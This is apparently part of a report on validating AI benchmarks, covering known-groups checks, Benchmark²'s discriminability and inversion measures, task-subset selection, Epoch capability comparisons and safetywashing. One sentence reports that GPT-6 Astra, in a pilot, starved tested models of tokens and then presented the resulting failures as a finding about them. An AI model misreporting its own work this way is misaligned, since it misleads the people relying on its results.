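A known-groups check needs an order of models that doesn't come from the metric under test. Developers usually take this order from the models' sizes or their scores on other benchmarks, but either can be wrong for the ability being tested. The gap between two models can also depend on how it is measured, which complicates the check. For example, METR's maintainers saw an improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that automated tests barely detected.

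### Size as the expected order

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume that a model with more parameters is stronger than a smaller one from the same family. They tested 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. They don't apply the rule between families, which is sensible because Qwen3-8B averaged 64.3% across the benchmarks, while Qwen2.5-72B, an earlier model with nine times as many parameters, averaged 63.4%.

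The four families contain ten pairs of models, which makes 150 comparisons over 15 benchmarks. The larger model scored higher in 149 of them and tied in the other, so size seems to be a good guide to strength within these families. But every benchmark therefore passes the known-groups check, including those that Qian and colleagues rate as poor, and telling the benchmarks apart requires a finer test.

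One of their measures is the *discriminability score*:

$$DS=\frac{\sigma}{\bar s}\sqrt{\frac{\text{pairs of models more than 2 points apart}}{\text{all pairs of models}}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores and $\bar s$ is their mean. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics, the mean was 19.4%, the standard deviation was 14.8 points, and 51 of the 55 pairs were more than 2 points apart. This gives a discriminability score of 0.74. ARC, a set of school science questions, had a mean of 86.8% and a standard deviation of 10.8 points, and its discriminability score was only 0.11.

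Most of that difference comes from dividing by the mean. If we count wrong answers instead of right ones, the spread stays the same, but the means become 80.6% for AIME and 13.2% for ARC. AIME's score then falls to 0.18 and ARC's rises to 0.73, although the models' answers haven't changed. The signal-to-noise ratio of Heineman and colleagues largely avoids this problem because it divides both the signal and the noise by a mean. The 2-point threshold is also too low for AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points, so a single lucky answer is enough to make two models count as different.

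### Tasks that a smaller model passes and a larger one fails

The other measure looks at single tasks. An *inversion* occurs when a model fails a task that a smaller model from its family passes. *Capability alignment deviation*, or CAD, is

$$CAD=e^{-12v},\qquad v=\frac{\text{inversions}}{\text{comparisons}},$$

where a comparison is one pair of models on one task. Despite the name, higher is better, and a benchmark without inversions scores 1. Qian and colleagues chose the constant 12 to spread the scores out. They consider a CAD above 0.6 good and one below 0.4 a sign of serious problems.

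Suppose a family of three models takes ten tasks.

| Number of tasks | Large model | Medium model | Small model | Inversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail | 0 |
| 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass | 1 |
| 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 2 |

The models score 90%, 70% and 50%, in the expected order. But three of the 30 comparisons are inversions, so $v=0.1$ and CAD is $e^{-1.2}\approx0.30$. By the paper's thresholds, this benchmark has serious problems.

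A benchmark can also get a high CAD just by being too hard for small models. The Llama family had a perfect 1.00 on AIME, but the study included only two Llama models and the smaller one solved nothing, so no inversion was possible. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, the smaller Llama solved 0.7% and the family's CAD was 0.93. That CAD corresponds to an inversion rate of about 0.6%, so the larger Llama failed most of the few problems the smaller one solved.

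### A bad task or a real weakness

An inversion may come from a defect in the task. If the answer key says B when the right answer is C, a strong model that always answers C gets no credit, while a weak model that guesses will sometimes pick B. Ambiguous questions can also cause inversions. SIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, had the lowest CAD of the 15 (0.23), with values between 0.20 and 0.27 in every family. Qian and colleagues take this as evidence of flaws in its design. Their case would be stronger if the same questions had caused the inversions in all four families, but they don't report whether that happened.

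But the larger model may really be worse at the task. It may have learned a common misconception that the smaller one didn't, or it may treat an easy question as a trick question. A developer planning to replace the smaller model with the larger one has reason to keep such a task, because it shows where the replacement would do worse.

Many inversions may instead be due to chance. If the larger model passes a task in 80% of attempts and the smaller one in 60%, and their results are independent, the larger model will fail and the smaller one will pass 12% of the time ($0.2\times0.6$). A benchmark made up entirely of such tasks would have a CAD of about 0.24, nearly the same as SIQA's, even though the larger model is better at every task. It is unclear how much chance affected the real results, because *Benchmark²* says in its main text that the models always chose the most probable token but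 gives a temperature of 0.7 in its appendix.

Running both models several more times would show whether an inversion was luck. If it persists, someone who knows the subject can check the question and the answer key. If both are sound, the developer can change the names or numbers in the question and see whether the larger model still fails. These checks are slow for a benchmark with thousands of tasks, which is why deleting every inverted task automatically is appealing.

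### How deletion builds in the expected order

Deleting the two inverted tasks from the example raises its CAD to 1 and changes the models' scores from 90%, 70% and 50% to 100%, 75% and 37.5%. The large model's lead over the small one grows from 40 to 62.5 points, although neither model has changed.

The same procedure can create a gap between two equally good models. Suppose each model has an independent 50% chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks, and the tester believes the first model is stronger. On about 250 tasks, the first model will fail and the second will pass. Deleting those leaves about 750 tasks, of which the first model passed about 500 (67%) and the second about 250 (33%). If both models attempted the 750 tasks again, each would score about 50%.

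Qian and colleagues used both measures to select about 35% of the tasks, keeping only those with a CAD above 0.15. If they apply the same formula to single tasks, with ten pairs of models per task, one inversion gives a CAD of 0.30 and two give 0.09, so the filter would remove every task with two or more inversions. If the largest of three models in a family fails a task that the other two pass, the task already has two inversions, and the filter would remove it even if the other families behaved as expected.

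Qian and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.40, which by the same arithmetic removes any task with an inversion. In any draw from the remaining tasks, a smaller model therefore cannot score higher than a larger one from its family. Rankings from 100 random draws agreed perfectly with one another at this threshold, but their agreement with the full benchmark's ranking fell to 0.87 (Kendall's $\tau$). They attribute the lower agreement to too few tasks. Fewer tasks would normally also make rankings less stable, so the perfect stability probably comes from the filter.

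Agreement with the full ranking was 0.93 for tasks selected with the recommended threshold and 0.91 (standard deviation 0.04) for a random 35% of the tasks, so choosing fewer tasks at random gives most of the saving. The selected tasks had higher stability than the random ones (0.69 against 0.59) and a higher discriminability score (0.47 against 0.34). But the selection favored tasks that spread the models out in the expected order, so these higher scores are not independent evidence of quality.

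The paper includes a check on three models that were not used in the selection, the base versions of Qwen2.5. Their overall ranks among 14 models changed from 9th, 12th and 14th on the full benchmarks to 7th, 11th and 14th on the selected tasks. This test is rather easy because the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 were used in the selection, and the smallest base model averaged only 3.9%, so it would come last on almost any set of tasks. The paper also gives no result for a random selection of tasks on the same three models. Even for new models, agreement with the full benchmark can't show that the deleted tasks were bad.

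### Keeping only the tasks that separate models

*MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a much smaller share of the tasks. In its statistical model, a language model is in one of two hidden states for each question, "known" or "unknown". A question's discrimination is the difference between the two states in how plausible the right answer appears. If the answer's plausibility is 0.9 in the known state and 0.2 in the unknown state, the discrimination is 0.7. If it is 0.5 in both, the discrimination is 0 and the question can't separate models in the known state from models in the unknown state.

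On five benchmarks, questions with high discrimination matched the full benchmark's ranking more closely and predicted scores better. In the best case, 2.5% of the questions were enough to estimate the full score accurately. For a benchmark of 10,000 questions, that is 250 questions. A random sample of that size would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points for a model that gets half the questions right, so it is worth choosing the questions more carefully.

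Such a subset depends on the models that were available when someone chose it. A task that every current model fails separates none of them, but it may be the first to separate next year's models. If every model passes a task, a later failure on it can show that an update broke something. Selection can also drop specialized skills. If nine tenths of a benchmark tests algebra and one tenth tests geometry, a good geometry task may predict the overall score poorly, so a method that selects tasks for how well they predict that score may leave it out. A subset chosen to reproduce the full benchmark also reproduces its faults, such as a grader that favors long answers.

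Selection also finds tasks that separate models by luck. Suppose five stronger and five weaker models attempt 10,000 worthless tasks, and every model passes each task half the time at random. On about 550 of these tasks, the stronger group will have at least three more passes than the weaker one. A subset of 250 of those tasks would show a gap of at least 60 points between the groups, but on ten other models the gap would be about zero. Using more models in the selection makes such lucky tasks rarer, but only new results can show how many of the chosen tasks were lucky.

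Developers should therefore use one group of models to choose the tasks and another to measure separation, preferably from different companies, since models from one family tend to share strengths and errors. Anand's screened tasks also need to be tested on other models, because five systems were used to help select them. Comparing the selected tasks with a random subset of the same size, on the same new models, would show how much the selection improves separation. The ranking of the new models also has to come from outside the benchmark, because otherwise the test can show only that the subset and the full benchmark agree.

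### Two models that tie on one measure and not on another

Scores on other benchmarks are the usual alternative to size, especially for comparing models from different companies. The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch also grades models by hand on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) compared six models in this way. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

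*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes an earlier round, which tested the predecessors of those two. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, both averaging 65%. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects. A score is the share of rubric items met, counting the items that would apply to a human employee, and only 100% would mean that a model could take over a task. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a finding about those models.

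Unlike the hand grading, the general index separated the two models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on that index but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. If a developer takes the index as the true order, the hand grading seems to have missed a real difference, but if the developer trusts the hand grading, the 2-point lead does not seem to reflect one. These two results aren't enough to tell which view is right, and both measures may be right because they cover different work. An overall tie can also hide several differences that cancel out.

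The number of tasks also matters, and the October round had 11, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap would be $25/\sqrt{11}\approx7.5$ points. The 95% interval would extend almost 17 points on either side, so the tie would be compatible with a large lead for either model on work of this kind. If the gap varied less, the tie would be better evidence that the models are about equally strong on such work.

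The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. That makes sense for finding out what AI still can't do, but it removes a task on which Fable would have scored well. Scores from rounds with different tasks aren't directly comparable.

The index changes over time. Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's comparison but 166 in Mantell and Stewart's October newsletter. That two-point rise equals GPT-6 Astra's earlier lead over Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that the index switched on 4 November to a statistical model with better-justified uncertainty estimates.

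The order of the two newer models may also depend on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but describes it as bad at software engineering. A company that wants help with work like Epoch's should give more weight to Epoch's tasks, and could look for a gap between the models by adding more of those tasks and hiding the models' names from the graders. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are a poor choice for a known-groups check on a new metric. A pair that comes out in the same order on the index, GDPx and hand grading would be safer.

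### When stronger models should not score higher

Until now, this report has required a metric to give stronger models higher scores. If a metric is meant to measure a trait other than capability, such as honesty or lack of bias, doing so can count against it. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one score for general capability, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it. They use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

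Suppose a metric for honesty counts false statements in answers to 100 questions. The stronger model can answer 90 of them correctly and the weaker one can answer 60. Both make up answers to the remaining questions, and all the made-up answers are false. The stronger model makes 10 false statements and the weaker one makes 40, so the metric makes the stronger model look four times as honest. A better metric would measure how often each model says it doesn't know, using only the questions it can't answer, and both models would score zero.

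The two models in this example are equally dishonest, so a good metric for honesty should not separate them. To test whether the metric detects honesty, a developer needs to check that it clearly separates two systems of similar ability that differ in honesty, such as the same model with and without an instruction to bluff.

More recent results suggest that the problem persists. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy follows reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. The scores in *Benchmark²* show a similar pattern outside safety. EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence, and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, put 52 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. IFEval and IFBench, which both test how well models follow instructions, agreed on only 50. The paper's table of correlations gives a lower figure for EQ-Bench and MMLU-Pro, a $\tau$ of 0.67,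 which would mean agreement on about 46 pairs, but the published scores don't reproduce that figure.

This also weakens a third measure that Qian and colleagues use, which treats agreement with other benchmarks in the same field as a sign of quality. When a study mixes small and large models, almost any two benchmarks will agree to some extent because large models do better on both. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks risks being circular.

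A *partial correlation* estimates how much agreement remains when capability is held constant. If $X$ and $Y$ are two safety benchmarks and $C$ is general capability,

$$r_{XY\cdot C}=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XC}\,r_{YC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XC}^2)(1-r_{YC}^2)}}.$$

Suppose two honesty benchmarks correlate 0.72 with each other, and each correlates 0.85 with capability. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is $(0.72-0.7225)/0.2775$, or about −0.01, so capability alone could explain their agreement. If they had correlated 0.90 with each other, the partial correlation would be 0.64, and they would share something besides capability.

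A good safety benchmark can still correlate with capability. Understanding a request better may help a model recognize that it is harmful, and the companies with the strongest models may also do the most safety training. In those cases, holding capability constant would remove part of a real improvement in safety. Comparing systems that differ in safety but not in capability gives clearer evidence of what the benchmark measures than any adjustment to the scores of existing models.

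### Separating size from specific abilities

Statistical models that infer abilities from benchmark scores face the same problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines two kinds. One kind, *latent factor models*, which psychologists use to study human abilities, explains many test scores by a few unobserved abilities plus measurement error. These models do not account for a language model's size. Since size predicts most benchmark scores well, the main "ability" they find tends to be a stand-in for the number of parameters.

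*Observational scaling laws*, which come from computer science, also compress benchmark scores into a few numbers and use them to predict performance on other tasks. The compression is meant to account for all the variation in the scores, including measurement error. Kearns argues that the resulting abilities are hard to interpret and fit the original benchmarks too closely, and that the strongest of them again mostly reflects model size.

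Kearns's *structured capabilities model* puts size in a separate step. Size helps predict a model's abilities, and the abilities, with some measurement error, predict its scores. For a single ability, a simplified version is

$$\theta_m=a+b\log N_m+u_m,\qquad y_{mk}=c_k+\lambda_k\theta_m+e_{mk}.$$

Here $N_m$ is the number of parameters in model $m$, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, and $u_m$ is how far that ability is above or below the level predicted from the model's size. The model's score on benchmark $k$ is $y_{mk}$, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability, and $e_{mk}$ is measurement error. An ordinary latent factor model has only the second equation.

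For example, suppose the expected ability is 40 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 60 for one with 100 billion. If the small model's ability is 48 and the large one's is 55, the large model is better, but it is 5 points below expectation and the small one is 8 points above. A developer choosing a model to use needs to compare the abilities themselves, while a researcher asking whether a training method helped beyond the effect of size needs to compare each model's ability with what was expected.

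Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. The structured model fitted better than the latent factor models on measures that penalize complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than observational scaling laws did. This is stronger evidence than the better fit, because a model that had only fitted quirks of the original benchmarks should do worse on new ones. But it doesn't prove that researchers have named the abilities correctly, because familiarity with multiple-choice questions, for instance, could also carry over from one benchmark to another.

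Parameter count is also only a rough measure of general capability. In *Benchmark²*, Qwen3-8B scored as well as a model nine times its size, presumably because it was trained better. Adjusting for size would give Qwen3-8B a large positive $u_m$ on almost every benchmark, including one meant to measure honesty, so a researcher could still mistake the effect of better general training for greater honesty.
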